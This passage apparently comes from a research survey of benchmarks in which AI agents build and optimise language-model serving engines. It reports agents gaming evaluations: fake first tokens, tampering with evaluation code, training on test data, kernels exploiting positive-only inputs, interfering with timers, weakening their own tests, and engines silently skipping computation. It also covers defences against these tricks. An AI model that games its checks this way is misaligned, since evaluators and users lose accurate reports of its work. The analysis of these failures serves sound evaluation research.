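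Downloading an 8-bit version of the model is also ordinary engineering. vLLM can convert the original weights to 8 bits at launch, which should give about the same speed and accuracy as the download. The speedup is real, unlike that from a fake first token, and would benefit users. The benchmark's rules had already allowed the agents to download a complete serving engine, so using other people's work cannot be the objection.

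Using the original name looks worse, since it hides where the weights came from. A company would want to know that it was running a third party's files, which might differ from the original in more than their number format. But the reason may be innocent, because the benchmark's client probably requests the model by that name, and a server that listed another one might have failed the test.

The *Leaderboard integrity update* from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, defines reward hacking as using a loophole to solve a task without showing the ability that the task is meant to measure. By that definition, the verdict depends on whether *InferenceBench* is meant to measure the ability to quantize a model or to deliver a fast server. Its prompt mostly describes delivering a fast server, so an unclear rule seems a better explanation than cheating. Up to four of Opus 4.7's six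 flags may depend on this question alone. The two runs that tampered with the evaluation are violations under any interpretation.

Rank and colleagues closed this gap in their benchmark for training language models. Their judge accepts a modified version of the given model only if the agent made it, and their prompt forbids downloading a version already tuned to follow instructions. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, suggests that such specific rules were patches added after early trials. Rank and colleagues' account supports this. They updated the prompt and added the judge after an early Claude agent downloaded a tuned model instead of training one.

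### How common gaming is elsewhere

The stricter rules did not end the violations. In March 2026, Rank and colleagues reported 23 flags across five agents for training on test data. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest score, received 12 of them in 84 runs. Kimi K2.5 also submitted an existing tuned model after its own training attempts had failed, and noted this in its script.

Some of these violations were plainly deliberate, as when Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and changed only the function names. Others look more like lapses. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API, then did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues suspect that the rule was no longer in the model's context by then. They also see a link between capability and rule-breaking, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which finished second, received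 no flags.

Kernel benchmarks have similar problems. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), which compares GPU kernels with the limits of the hardware, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common violation, with 259 cases, was using a less precise number format than the task required. Another 134 submissions interfered with the timing functions, 100 hid work from the timer, and 67 reused stored results. Lower precision is a standard optimization in *InferenceBench*, so part of the difference between the benchmarks' violation rates comes from their rules rather than the agents' conduct.

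Zhang and colleagues found a kernel by GPT-5.5 that appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. The kernel was supposed to replace negative numbers with zero, but the test inputs were all positive, so it returned them unchanged. Hidden tests with negative, very small and larger numbers affected the results on 11.6% of the problems, though some of those failures may have been unintentional bugs.

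| Benchmark | Date | Flagged or affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InferenceBench*, standard prompt | April 2026 | 11 of 180 runs | 6% |
| *InferenceBench*, shorter prompt | 2026 | 8 of 24 runs | 33% |
| Rank and colleagues, Opus 4.6 only | March 2026 | 12 of 84 runs | 14% |
| *SOL-ExecBench* | March 2026 | 589 submissions | 14.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | May 2026 | problems affected by hidden tests | 11.6% |

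The shares are not directly comparable, because *SOL-ExecBench* counts every submission an agent made, while *InferenceBench* counts one final server per run. But they show that gaming is common enough to change rankings. The problem persists in newer models. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard scaffold. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated the cheating attempts.

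### Defences and their gaps

Hidden seeds protect against servers tuned to particular requests or questions. When scoring runs outside the agent's environment, the agent gains nothing by changing its own copy of the evaluation code. After the cases reported by Rank and colleagues, *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) similarly used evaluation scripts that the agent cannot change. Neither hidden seeds nor outside scoring stops a fake first token, because the server sends it in response to every request, including official ones.

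Plausibility limits can catch that trick. No server could actually process an 8,000-token prompt on one H100 in 3 milliseconds, so a benchmark could automatically hold any such result for inspection. A limit would also have flagged GPT-5.4's prefill results with Qwen3-8B, which the gate accepted even though they appear to be faster than the hardware allows. Limits cannot detect a server whose reported speed is only moderately inflated, or one that substitutes a smaller model and runs it at a plausible speed.

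A better measurement can remove the incentive to send a fake token. Sending an early space lowers TTFT but not the total time from request to finished answer. If Scenario A asked for single-token answers, the total time would be almost all prefill, and the client could compare that token with the original model's. The combined score in Scenario D doesn't remove the incentive. Cutting TTFT from 100 to 3 milliseconds with a fake token would roughly triple the score, while adding very little to the average time per token over an answer of 1,840 tokens.

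Kernel benchmarks have moved toward checking that measured speedups are real. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete serving framework, so any work the kernel postpones either counts toward time to first token (TTFT) and time per output token (TPOT) or leads to wrong answers. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Huawei's Ascend processors, gives credit for speed only if it can verify the output and trace the measured time to the submitted kernel.

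Inspection is still necessary to catch violations that leave the timing accurate, such as using a forbidden model. It works best with complete records, which Terminal-Bench now requires for every successful attempt. Terminal-Bench gives a hacked attempt zero, the same as a failed one, and *InferenceBench* scores a flagged run the same as a broken server. An agent that has no working server near the deadline therefore can't lower its score by trying to cheat.

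## Building a complete server for recorded coding sessions

The servers in *InferenceBench* answer separate requests of similar length, and agents may download a finished engine. Zhong and colleagues changed both conditions in ServerBench (November 2026). The agent has eight hours and no internet access. It starts with a minimal server built on the Transformers library, which handles one request at a time and stores no results between requests. The agent must turn this into a complete server for one of three model and GPU pairings, and the benchmark then replays recorded coding-agent sessions against it.

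The rules forbid truncating prompts, approximating the computation or lowering the model's numerical precision. Agents therefore cannot use quantization, a standard way to gain speed in *InferenceBench*. They have to rely on caching, scheduling, speculative decoding and faster GPU code.

### How the sessions work

At every turn, a coding agent resends the whole conversation with the output of its latest tool call added, such as the results of a file search. It cannot send each request until the server has answered the previous one. Some agents also start subagents to work on parts of the task in parallel, then wait for their results.

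The recordings come from AgentX, a public test that the analysis firm SemiAnalysis runs on serving systems. ServerBench uses the data set that NVIDIA's *Replaying Agentic Coding Sessions with Weka Traces* lists as the full AgentX collection of 393 sessions. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*, users of Claude Code opted in to the recording, and every session has at least 20 requests. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and 44% of the sessions include subagents.

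The published data contain no prompts or code. SemiAnalysis replaces each input with a chain of hashes, one for each block of 64 tokens, so two requests that begin alike share their first hashes. A replay fills the blocks with synthetic text, which preserves the lengths and shared beginnings but not the meaning. Zhong and colleagues also keep the recorded pauses between turns, but when no request is in progress, they shorten longer pauses to ten seconds.

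The replay sends each request only after the server has finished the answers that request depends on, so a faster server receives more requests in the same time. The agent decides how many sessions its server handles at once.

### Techniques that independent requests do not reward

Prefix caching matters far more here than for requests with nothing in common, which don't benefit from it. In an example from SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology*, the last request of a session has 236,500 tokens of context. The server takes 234,900 of them from the KV cache and runs only 1,600 through prefill. Without the cache, it would prefill 148 times as many. vLLM (2026) reports that more than 96% of all input in these sessions is reusable, so a server without the cache would do about 25 times the prefill work.

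The server also has to keep the cache between turns. Mistral-7B's cache takes up 128 KiB per token, so one median prompt would need 18.6 GB, slightly more than the throughput scenario of *InferenceBench* needs for all 64 of its simultaneous requests. A GPU can hold only a few such sessions. While a tool runs, the server can move a session's cache to the computer's main memory and bring it back for the next turn.

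Sessions also mix short turns with long new prompts. By default, vLLM processes prompts in order of arrival, so one long prompt can delay many short turns. When vLLM limited each request to 512 prompt tokens per step while serving DeepSeek V4 Pro, total tokens processed per GPU rose by up to 93%, and the slower sessions received their answers about 2.3 times as fast. The long request waited longer for its first token. This limit would make little difference in a workload of uniform requests. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* notes that such differences can change which system wins a comparison.

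### Dollars per dollar

ServerBench calculates its score, dollars per dollar, as follows:

score = Σ (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) / GPU cost

The sum includes only completed requests that meet both the TTFT and TPOT targets. The table shows the fixed prices and targets for each pairing. All GPUs are Nvidia L40s at $0.82 per hour.

| | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma E4B | Qwen3.8 27B (4-bit) |
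|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Longest context, tokens | 1,048,576 | 131,072 | 1,048,576 |
| Price per million input tokens | $0.104 | $0.020 | $0.090 |
| Price per million output tokens | $0.186 | $0.100 | $2.657 |
| TTFT target | 4.1 s | 2.5 s | 10.3 s |
| TPOT target | 23.5 ms | 121.7 ms | 48.4 ms |
| Sessions at once, SGLang reference | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Sessions at once, vLLM reference | 1 | 8 | 1 |

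The final replay lasts 30 minutes, so two GPUs cost about $0.82, or $0.83 if the measured window runs slightly over. A server that earns $3.65 from qualifying requests in that time scores 3.65 / 0.83 = 4.40. On Qwen3.5 9B, a request of median length is worth about 1.5 cents, so earning $3.65 takes about 245 such requests, or one every seven seconds.

The output tokens contribute less than 1% of that request's value. Decode speed still matters, because if the answer misses the TPOT target, the value of the whole prompt is lost.

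The score also equals the gross value per dollar of all completed requests multiplied by the share of that value that qualifies. On Qwen3.5 9B, Claude Sonnet 5.5's server had a higher gross value per dollar than Claude Opus 5.5's (6.42 compared with 5.56), but Opus 5.5's server scored slightly higher because more of its requests were on time. To score higher, it needed a qualifying share at least 1.15 times as large as Sonnet 5.5's.

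The benchmark credits servers with the full input price for cached tokens, but providers often charge less for them, so a score above 1 does not mean that an operator would make a profit. Anthropic's price for cached input to Claude Opus 5, which vLLM quotes, is a tenth of the normal input price. With the same discount and 96% of the input cached, a score of 4.40 on Qwen3.5 9B would fall to about 0.6. Comparisons between servers would change much less because the discount would apply to all of them.

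### How the targets were set

Zhong and colleagues used SGLang and vLLM to set the targets before any agent started. For each engine, they chose the number of simultaneous sessions that gave the highest gross value. They then replayed five random draws of sessions and set each target to the highest 90th percentile from any replay, so at least nine in ten reference requests met each target.

The targets depend on the load on the reference engines. Gemma is the smallest of the three models but has by far the loosest TPOT target, probably because vLLM was serving eight sessions on one GPU. The loose target let agents run many sessions at once, and some of their Gemma servers handled 32 or 40.

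### Checks on the output

After the replay, the benchmark tests the server on 20 held-out questions. The server passes if it gets at most two fewer right than a plain implementation of the same model. This can catch a broken server but cannot reliably catch a modest loss of accuracy. If the plain implementation gets 16 right, for example, 14 are enough, and a damaged server with a 65% chance of answering each question correctly would still pass about four times in ten.

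Other checks partly make up for this. The benchmark compares token identifiers with the streamed text, tests long prompts and checks that answers can end naturally. The original model also scores up to 16 suspicious passages, such as long repetitions. The benchmark accepts tokens up to about 55 times less likely than the model's top choice, a log-probability gap of 4.0. An AI agent then reviews the code and the recorded commands, and people investigate suspected violations.

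### Results for 11 models

Eleven models each built one server for each of the three pairings. Of the 33 servers, 22 passed all checks, and 13 scored higher than the stronger of the two reference engines. The failure rate of one in three is close to that in *InferenceBench*, although these models are newer and had four times as much time. The largest gain was on Gemma, where Sonnet 5.5 scored 2.97, or 4.87 times the vLLM reference.

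That run used about $31 of API tokens, compared with $104 for Opus 5.5 on the same pairing. On Qwen3.5 9B, the cost ranged from less than $2 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to $127 for Kimi K3. Each model had only one run per pairing, so differences in ranking could be due to luck rather than skill.

The reference engines were SGLang, with settings from its published cookbook, and vLLM. Zhong and colleagues chose only the number of sessions by measurement and report no parameter search. The 13 servers' wins are therefore comparable to those of the seven agents that beat untuned vLLM in *InferenceBench*. None of those seven beat a search program on the aggregate result, and the new wins do not show whether agents can now do so.

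The references may have left a lot of performance unused. On Qwen3.5 9B, both engines did best with a single session, even though they had two GPUs. The likely reason is that additional sessions pushed earlier conversations out of GPU memory, so the engine had to process them again. Storing caches in main memory would help, and vLLM now has options for this. The 512-token limit described above is also adjustable. Searching over such options would produce a much more demanding baseline.

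### More capacity before more load

In the best runs, agents adjusted the number of sessions as they improved the server. More sessions raise the gross value until the server can't keep up and requests start to miss their targets, which means they add no value. Sonnet 5.5's Gemma server averaged 1.30 with two sessions and 2.97 with 32.

Better code also helps at a fixed load. On two new draws of 16 sessions each, Opus 5.5's sixth version for Qwen3.5 9B earned 1.35 and 1.15 times as much as its first. More of that gain came from punctuality than from gross value. On two other draws, the second version had already earned 1.88 and 1.32 times as much as the first, so the gain depends heavily on which sessions the replay includes.

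The high-scoring servers tended to combine speculative decoding, scheduling that accounts for the latency targets, and storage in main memory. All the audited servers reused results between turns, so this technique alone did not distinguish the best ones.

### Tests that resemble the workload

The kind of speculative decoding that Claude Opus 5 rejected after a test on random text was prompt lookup, which searches the existing text for the last few tokens and guesses that the same continuation will follow. Coding agents often repeat parts of files, so it needs no second model. Zhong and colleagues measured how many tokens each step produced with seven guesses:

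| Prompts | Replies | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| from the workload | from the workload | 2.64 |
| synthetic | from the workload | 1.74 |
| from the workload | synthetic | 1.25 |
| synthetic | synthetic | 1.24 |

Almost none of the benefit appears with the synthetic replies. Tuning on them also leads to a poor setting, because three guesses work best with synthetic replies and seven with real ones. In two replays on Opus 5.5's Gemma server, seven guesses earned 3.0% and 3.9% more than three.

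The experiment in which Claude Opus 5 began using speculation after seeing real replies is slightly weaker evidence than it sounds. Along with the 205 replies, the agent received measurements of how well prompt lookup worked on them, so it did not have to think of the right test itself.

Across all runs, realistic testing was associated with better results. In runs whose servers scored at least twice the strongest reference, 49% of the changes that agents kept had first shown a gain in a relevant test, compared with 25% in failed runs. The best runs also completed a usable replay after a median of 0.9 hours, compared with three hours for valid servers that scored below the reference. These correlations may not be causal, because a stronger model would probably both test earlier and write better code.

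A single replay can give a misleading score, even if the replay is realistic. On Qwen3.8 27B, Opus 5.5 raised the load from 10 to 16 sessions and revised the scheduling, and its score rose from 2.20 to 2.99. The agent recognized that the server was overloaded but judged that the extra value outweighed the missed targets. Near the deadline, a version with a repaired scheduler was still warming up, so the agent submitted the version that had completed one 15-minute replay. That version scored 0.48 in the final evaluation.

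The qualifying share fell from 76.0% to 16.8%, while the gross value fell only from about 3.9 to 2.9, so most of the loss came from late answers. The development replay began with unusually few active streams of requests, near the 4th percentile of 128 other random draws, while the final one was near the median. Checking those 128 draws took less than eight seconds on an ordinary processor. The shorter replay mattered less, since 15-minute scores are on average only 4% to 21% higher than 30-minute ones, whereas five-minute scores are 42% to 70% higher.

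### Faults that short tests missed

Several agents broke their servers with changes that passed a quick test. Qwen3.8-Max-0902 tightened the rule for admitting new requests, then checked it with a short prompt and a replay that completed 11 requests. Under the new rule, the server could never start prompts in a certain range of lengths, even when it was idle. The final evaluation stalled on a 315,000-token prompt.

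During a replay, Kimi K3's prefix cache crashed and a numerical error appeared. Kimi K3 fixed the numerical error and successfully retested one long prompt on a fresh server. That test did not trigger the crash, which occurred only when the server stored the same prompt prefix a second time, and the crash recurred in the final evaluation.

Opus 5.5 found a similar fault on Gemma by making it more likely to occur. Opus had added a mechanism that interrupts requests and later restores their cache, so it shrank the cache until requests were constantly interrupted. Some answers were invalid because the server was reading memory it had never filled. The server passed all three repetitions of the stress test with the repair and failed all three without it.

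In eight of the 11 failed runs, a related symptom appeared before the agent submitted its server. Agents often found a warning sign but did not follow it up. They had checked only five of the 33 submitted servers to confirm that answers end naturally under load or in long contexts.

### VibeServe

*VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) split the work among a team of agents. A planning agent tracks open issues and past attempts and picks the next task. One agent then writes the code, another checks its correctness, and a third measures its speed, each in its own context. *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent that checks its own work may quietly weaken the test to get a difficult change accepted. The agents also have a library of 82 reference files on serving techniques, drawn partly from the code of existing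 engines.

The November 2026 version reports seven tasks:

| Task | Baseline | Speed relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 | vLLM | about equal |
| Qwen3.5-397B on four AMD MI300As, chat sessions | tuned SGLang | 2.33× |
| Qwen3-32B on an H100, code edits with a predicted answer | vLLM | 5.95× |
| Olmo-Hybrid-7B on an L4, long shared prompt | vLLM | 3.45× |
| Moonshine speech recognition on an L4 | vLLM plugin | 1.69× |
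| Llama-3.1-8B on a MacBook, structured output | plain decoding | 2.6× |
| Show-o2 image generation on an H100 / a MacBook | PyTorch | 1.27× / 6.27× |

Many of the large gains come from features that the baseline lacks. In the code-editing task, the user supplies a likely answer, and the agents' server checks it 16 tokens at a time. The gain shrinks from 5.95× to 2.0× when vLLM also uses speculative decoding. For Olmo-Hybrid, agents that started from vLLM's code matched the new server in about half the time, so that gain did not require a new engine.

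Two further experiments compared a new engine with a version of SGLang that agents had improved. In the experiment on Qwen3.5-397B, each team had 105 hours. The new engine reached 2,242 tokens per second within the latency limits, 1.37 times the improved SGLang's 1,637. Speculative decoding, which the SGLang team failed to get working, raised throughput by 16% to 20%. Without that difference, the new engine would have been about 1.14 to 1.18 times as fast as the improved SGLang.

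The other experiment replayed coding sessions from another collection, TraceLab, on AMD MI250 GPUs, with Opus 5.5 in Claude Code. About 25 hours after the first measurement, the new engine produced 1,375 tokens per second and SGLang 815. In the new engine, a step that checks a guessed token took only 1.25 times as long as a normal one. In SGLang it took 2.6 times as long, so it would have had to produce more than 2.6 tokens to increase speed. Kamahori and colleagues attribute this to SGLang's general-purpose structure, where such a change involves many components. However, the team with the new engine used $879 worth of API tokens, compared with $441 for the SGLang team, and each side had only one run.

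Dividing the work among agents seems to have helped GPT-5.5, which ran at medium reasoning effort in Codex CLI. On the Llama task, the full team reached about 10,000 tokens per second in 25 hours. A single agent reached 617 in 35 hours and repeatedly skipped its own tests, and a team without the reference library stopped at 1,100. The agents in ServerBench did much better without such a team, but they were newer models running at maximum effort on a different task. The Llama server cost about $744 in API tokens and GPU time, and the Qwen3.5-397B server cost about $3,300.

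### SEIS

In *SEIS*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents improve an existing engine over many sessions. The agents started with mini-sglang, a compact engine that already has a paged cache and CUDA graphs, and had to make it generate text faster for one user at a time. The engine ran Qwen3-0.6B on an H100. Each session lasted up to two hours and passed its code and a written report to the next. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex each worked through 12 chains of 20 sessions.

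The best engine, built by Opus 5, raised the speed from 594 to 1,942 tokens per second (3.27×). It was also 2.81 to 3.10 times as fast as vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM. Xu and colleagues had tuned these engines' number formats, speculative decoding and attention backends, so this is stronger evidence than the ServerBench results that the gain came from more than a configuration search. This tuning hardly helped, and the selected versions of vLLM and SGLang used 16-bit weights and no speculative decoding.

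The tests used a small model and a single user, which favoured new code. The model's weights take up about 1.2 GB, which an H100 can read in 0.36 milliseconds, but the original engine needed 1.7 milliseconds per token. Much of that time went into small GPU programs, which the agents cut from 403 to 134 per token. Reading weights takes up a larger share of the time for larger models, so the same changes would probably speed them up less. Xu and colleagues did not test simultaneous requests.

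An agent first considered speculative decoding in the fifth session of a chain, but the first working version came in session 14. In one chain, a session-10 agent measured 1.9 tokens per checking step, but each checking step took as long as 2.2 normal steps, so it sensibly decided against the method. Two other chains gave up because a bug in their simulation produced a count of about 1.0 tokens per step, when the correct count was 2.3. Later sessions picked up such mistakes from the reports. Once one chain had a working version, two others saw its code and adopted it within a single session.

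The measured benefit of speculation was 6% when answers ended naturally and 24% when the test forced each answer to 256 tokens. This suggests that forced answer lengths, which ServerBench and *InferenceBench* both use, overstate how much speculation would help real users.

Many of the fast engines were also incomplete. For every token, a model computes a score for each entry in its vocabulary, but nine of GPT-5.6 Sol's 12 final engines skipped some of these scores. One left out 39% of the vocabulary but lost only 1.4 percentage points on a test of school mathematics, because English questions with numerical answers use few of the missing entries. Another engine skipped the attention calculation in one layer at certain text lengths. In total, 13 of the 24 engines either skipped calculations or lost more than three points on a task. These were all 12 by GPT-5.6 Sol and one by Opus 5. All 13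 had passed the automatic checks that decided which code the next session inherited, and Xu and colleagues found the missing vocabulary only by reading the code.

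## Changing the code of production serving software

Developers usually improve a production engine in small steps rather than rewriting it. Several benchmarks test whether agents can do this, mostly by having them repeat changes that human experts have already made.

### From a merged change to a task

A developer who wants to change vLLM or SGLang submits a pull request, which contains the new code and often the developer's own speed measurements. If the maintainers approve it, they merge it into the engine. To turn a merged change into a task, researchers restore the code to its state just before the merge, describe the bottleneck without revealing the solution, and keep the developer's version as a reference. The agent edits the old code, and the researchers test its patch and the developer's with the same speed benchmark.

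Nangia, Mishra and colleagues (2026) built the 54 tasks in *ISO-Bench* this way, 39 from vLLM and 15 from SGLang. They searched 23,655 recorded changes for words such as "latency" and "cache", then used a language model, followed by manual review, to pick out genuine optimizations. They also dropped changes that touched about ten or more files. The tasks are therefore mostly local changes, because redesigning an engine's scheduler or cache usually affects many files.

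In one task, vLLM rearranged data for the attention operation in a place that CUDA graphs did not cover, which used extra processor time. An agent moved the rearrangement elsewhere, as the expert had done, and throughput rose by 21%.

Agents had 120 minutes and one H100 per task. For most serving tests, the score compares the agent's TTFT with the expert's:

difference = (expert's TTFT − agent's TTFT) / expert's TTFT

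When a test produces no time-to-first-token (TTFT) measurement, the same comparison uses throughput. A patch beats the expert if it is more than 5% better, is similar if it is within 5%, and is worse if it is more than 5% behind. A patch that crashes the benchmark fails. Only patches that beat the expert or are similar count as successes.

The bands allow for measurement noise, but they can give misleading results for small or partial gains. If the expert cut TTFT from 100 to 80 milliseconds and the agent cut it to 85, the agent achieved three quarters of the gain but gets no credit because it is 6% behind the expert. If the expert only cut TTFT to 96 milliseconds, an agent that changed nothing would be 4% behind and would count as similar.

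Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge, also compares each patch with the expert's. It decides whether the agent worked on the relevant code, meaning the same place or the same module. Together, the two checks give four outcomes:

- **True success:** relevant code, and a result that beats or is similar to the expert's
- **Good intent, bad execution:** relevant code, but a slower or broken result
- **Lucky win:** other code, but a result that beats or is similar to the expert's
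- **Complete failure:** other code, and a slower or broken result

### Opposite rankings on two engines

Nangia and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5 in Codex CLI, and both models in a modified version of TRAE-Agent, an open-source scaffold from ByteDance. The table shows how many tasks had each outcome.

| Engine | Agent | True success | Good intent, bad execution | Lucky win | Complete failure | True success rate |
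|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Claude Code | 18 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 46.2% |
| vLLM | TRAE, Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 20 | 2 | 6 | 28.2% |
| vLLM | Codex CLI | 8 | 20 | 5 | 6 | 20.5% |
| vLLM | TRAE, GPT-5 | 7 | 27 | 1 | 4 | 17.9% |
| SGLang | Claude Code | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 26.7% |
| SGLang | TRAE, Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| SGLang | Codex CLI | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |
| SGLang | TRAE, GPT-5 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 86.7% |

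Claude Code ranked first on vLLM and last on SGLang, and the reverse was true of TRAE with GPT-5. Across all 54 tasks, the four agents were almost equal, with 20 to 23 true successes each.

There are only 15 SGLang tasks, so each is worth 6.7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 96% for TRAE with GPT-5, and from 11% to 52% for Claude Code. The intervals do not overlap, so chance alone probably does not explain the gap. But the gap depends partly on the judge. If Claude Code's three lucky wins counted as successes, it would have seven, compared with 12 for the same model in TRAE. A difference that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

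Nangia and colleagues link the reversal to the agents' methods. Claude Code rarely used the expert's technique on either engine. The other agents often did, with good results on SGLang. On vLLM, TRAE with GPT-5 matched the expert's technique most often but had the fewest true successes, so using the expert's technique was not enough to succeed. The expert patches are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

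The study's main conclusion is that agents fail in execution rather than understanding. TRAE with GPT-5 worked on the relevant code in 34 of the 39 vLLM tasks but succeeded in only seven. In one failure, TRAE with Sonnet 4.5 replaced a slow text search with a faster method, as the task intended, but its code did not run.

The task description already identifies the bottleneck, so this is weaker evidence of understanding than it appears. The "bad execution" group also includes both broken patches and working ones that performed more than 5% worse than the expert's.

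### When a speedup counts as luck

Across both engines, 100 patches performed better than or similarly to the expert's, and the judge classified 15 of them as lucky wins. The *ISO-Bench* project page (2026) describes such gains as coincidental and unlikely to generalize, but that is not true of every possible case.

Some fast patches break the model. TRAE with Sonnet 4.5 sped up the Bamba-9B model by hard-coding a dimension that the original code computed from the data, and accuracy fell from 32% to 0%. The judge had already objected that the agent changed unrelated code, but that reason is doubtful because the patch edited the file named in the task. The accuracy test, which covers all fast patches, would have caught the fault without the judge.

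Other lucky wins may involve no speedup at all, because a patch with no effect counts as similar to the expert's whenever the expert's gain was small. Comparing the patched code's speed with the original's would reveal these cases without a judge.

A lucky win can also be a sound improvement to code the expert did not change, and calling it luck penalizes the agent for finding a different solution. Agents are told to improve performance on a given benchmark, and such a patch does that. A maintainer might even be able to merge it alongside the expert's. Either patch might not help with other workloads, but both could be tested on a second one.

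The published counts do not separate these cases, and the judge is not reliable enough to tell them apart. Nangia and colleagues used a single judge and did not compare its verdicts with human reviewers' verdicts. They also gave it the expert's patch, so it may favor solutions similar to that patch.

### How far models have moved since

The models in *ISO-Bench* date from 2025, so its success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. The three open-weight models it tested all failed completely. One, MiniMax-M2.1, wrote 2,412 times that it needed to use its tools but never used any.

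Agents have improved quickly on GSO, a similar benchmark. It counts a patch as successful if it achieves at least 95% of the expert's speedup and passes correctness tests. Early agents succeeded on fewer than 5% of its tasks, according to Nangia and colleagues. The Stanford AIMS Lab lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 44% and GPT-5.5 at 40%, and both have since been overtaken.

In November 2026, Zhou and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code matched or beat the human-built reference on all six of their AI development tasks, with an average index of 1.25. The other ten agents averaged 0.60.

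### Credit only for beating the expert

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Φ-Bench*, cover more of the software behind language models, including training, data handling and serving. Their 85 tasks come from merged changes, from code with a part removed, and from problems that experts chose from research papers. Each task runs on one Nvidia H20 GPU. There are three formats:

- 55 tasks ask for one kernel or function in a single file.
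- 20 tasks ask for a feature or an optimization that usually involves several files.
- 10 tasks give only a performance goal and allow changes anywhere in the code.

Tasks that ask for a function to work are worth one point if every test passes and nothing otherwise. For tasks about speed, the score is

ln(agent's speedup / expert's speedup) / ln(expert's speedup)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Both speedups are relative to the original code. If the expert made the code 1.5 times as fast, an agent that also reaches 1.5× scores zero. At 1.8× it scores 0.45, and it needs 2.25×, the square of the expert's speedup, for full marks.

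Before the limits apply, this score equals Dong and colleagues' logarithmic score minus one, so matching the reference earns zero points instead of one.

Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score in September 2026, at 36.5%. An agent that matched the expert on every speed task would score zero on those tasks, so the score is not the share of tasks solved. The table shows four of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code, all at maximum reasoning effort.

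| Model | Single file | Several files | Whole system | Overall | Inference and serving only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.2% | 21.6% | 62.9% | 36.5% | 26.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 26.1% | 19.6% | 56.4% | 28.1% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.5% | 14.0% | 40.3% | 24.5% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 16.1% | 11.5% | 2.0% | 13.3% | 3.9% |

All eight models did worse on tasks that span several files than on single-file tasks, which Ding and colleagues consider the main weakness. But the stronger models scored highest on the whole-system tasks, which give the least guidance. This is probably in part because agents could submit up to 16 solutions to a whole-system task and get feedback on each, but only one for a kernel task. The expert solutions to the whole-system tasks may also have been easier to beat.

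Scores varied widely between the nine subject areas. The highest score was 57.4% in system assurance (by GLM 5.2) and 57.1% in input and output (by Opus 5), but 5.4% in hardware and edge devices. An area has about nine tasks on average, so one task can shift its score by roughly 11 points, but chance probably doesn't explain the low hardware scores, because all eight models did badly there. Ding and colleagues conclude that the models lack hardware knowledge. The scores could also be low because the expert solutions are strong, since models get no credit on speed tasks for coming close to the expert.

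Ding and colleagues also examined how three models worked on one of the whole-system tasks. When one of its edits seemed to slow the program down, Opus 5 found that the edit had forced the software to recompile. It repeated the comparison under equal conditions, found no slowdown and kept the edit. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often changed several things at once and wasted a submission on a trained model that could not be loaded. This fits the serving runs, where careful testing mattered as much as ideas, but the evidence comes from a single task.

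### Features that have to work in a live server

Much of the work on a serving engine involves making new features work rather than making old ones faster. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) has 53 tasks built from changes merged into SGLang since December 2025. The tasks include support for new models, new forms of speculative decoding, and repairs to caching and scheduling. The median expert solution changes 553 lines in seven files, but the median instruction is only 200 words long.

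An agent gets credit only if its patch passes every hidden test. Some tests check the new behavior and must fail on the old code. Others check existing behavior and must pass both before and after the change. Three tasks also require a minimum speed.

The agents cannot browse the web, which keeps them from looking up the expert's solution. In a pilot with internet access, Williams and colleagues ran three GPT-5.6 models at the second-highest reasoning effort. In 32% of the tasks, at least one model retrieved the original pull request or a file that the expert had changed. *ISO-Bench* allowed network access for downloads and logged it, so its agents could in principle have done the same.

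In September 2026, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved an average of 75% of the tasks over three runs with the mini-SWE-agent 2.4.3 scaffold. The weakest of the 11 models, Inkling S, solved 35%. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 64% for $0.95 per task, compared with $17.40 for Opus 5. The two leading models scored no higher with their own companies' scaffolds. Sol solved 74% with Codex CLI 0.144.5, and Opus 5 solved 70% with Claude Code 2.1.241.

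Williams and colleagues excluded 28 candidate tasks because agents solved them too often, and 13 because no agent solved them. They also left out work that needs several GPUs. The 75% therefore does not mean that agents could do three quarters of the work on SGLang.

Averaged over all 11 models, agents solved 75% of the tasks on kernels, quantization and performance but only 43% of those that add support for a model or backend. Supporting a new model usually involves more parts of the engine. Agents solved 48% of the tasks whose tests covered several parts, compared with 69% of those whose tests covered only one.

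For 19 tasks, the tests also start a real server, load the actual model and send it requests. Of the 435 patches that passed all other tests on these tasks, 147 failed the live-server tests. Without those tests, the success rate would have been 69.4% instead of 45.9%. One task was to serve a Gemma 4 model that sends each token through eight of its 128 expert subnetworks. In 16 of 33 attempts, the patch passed the other tests but could not serve the model correctly.

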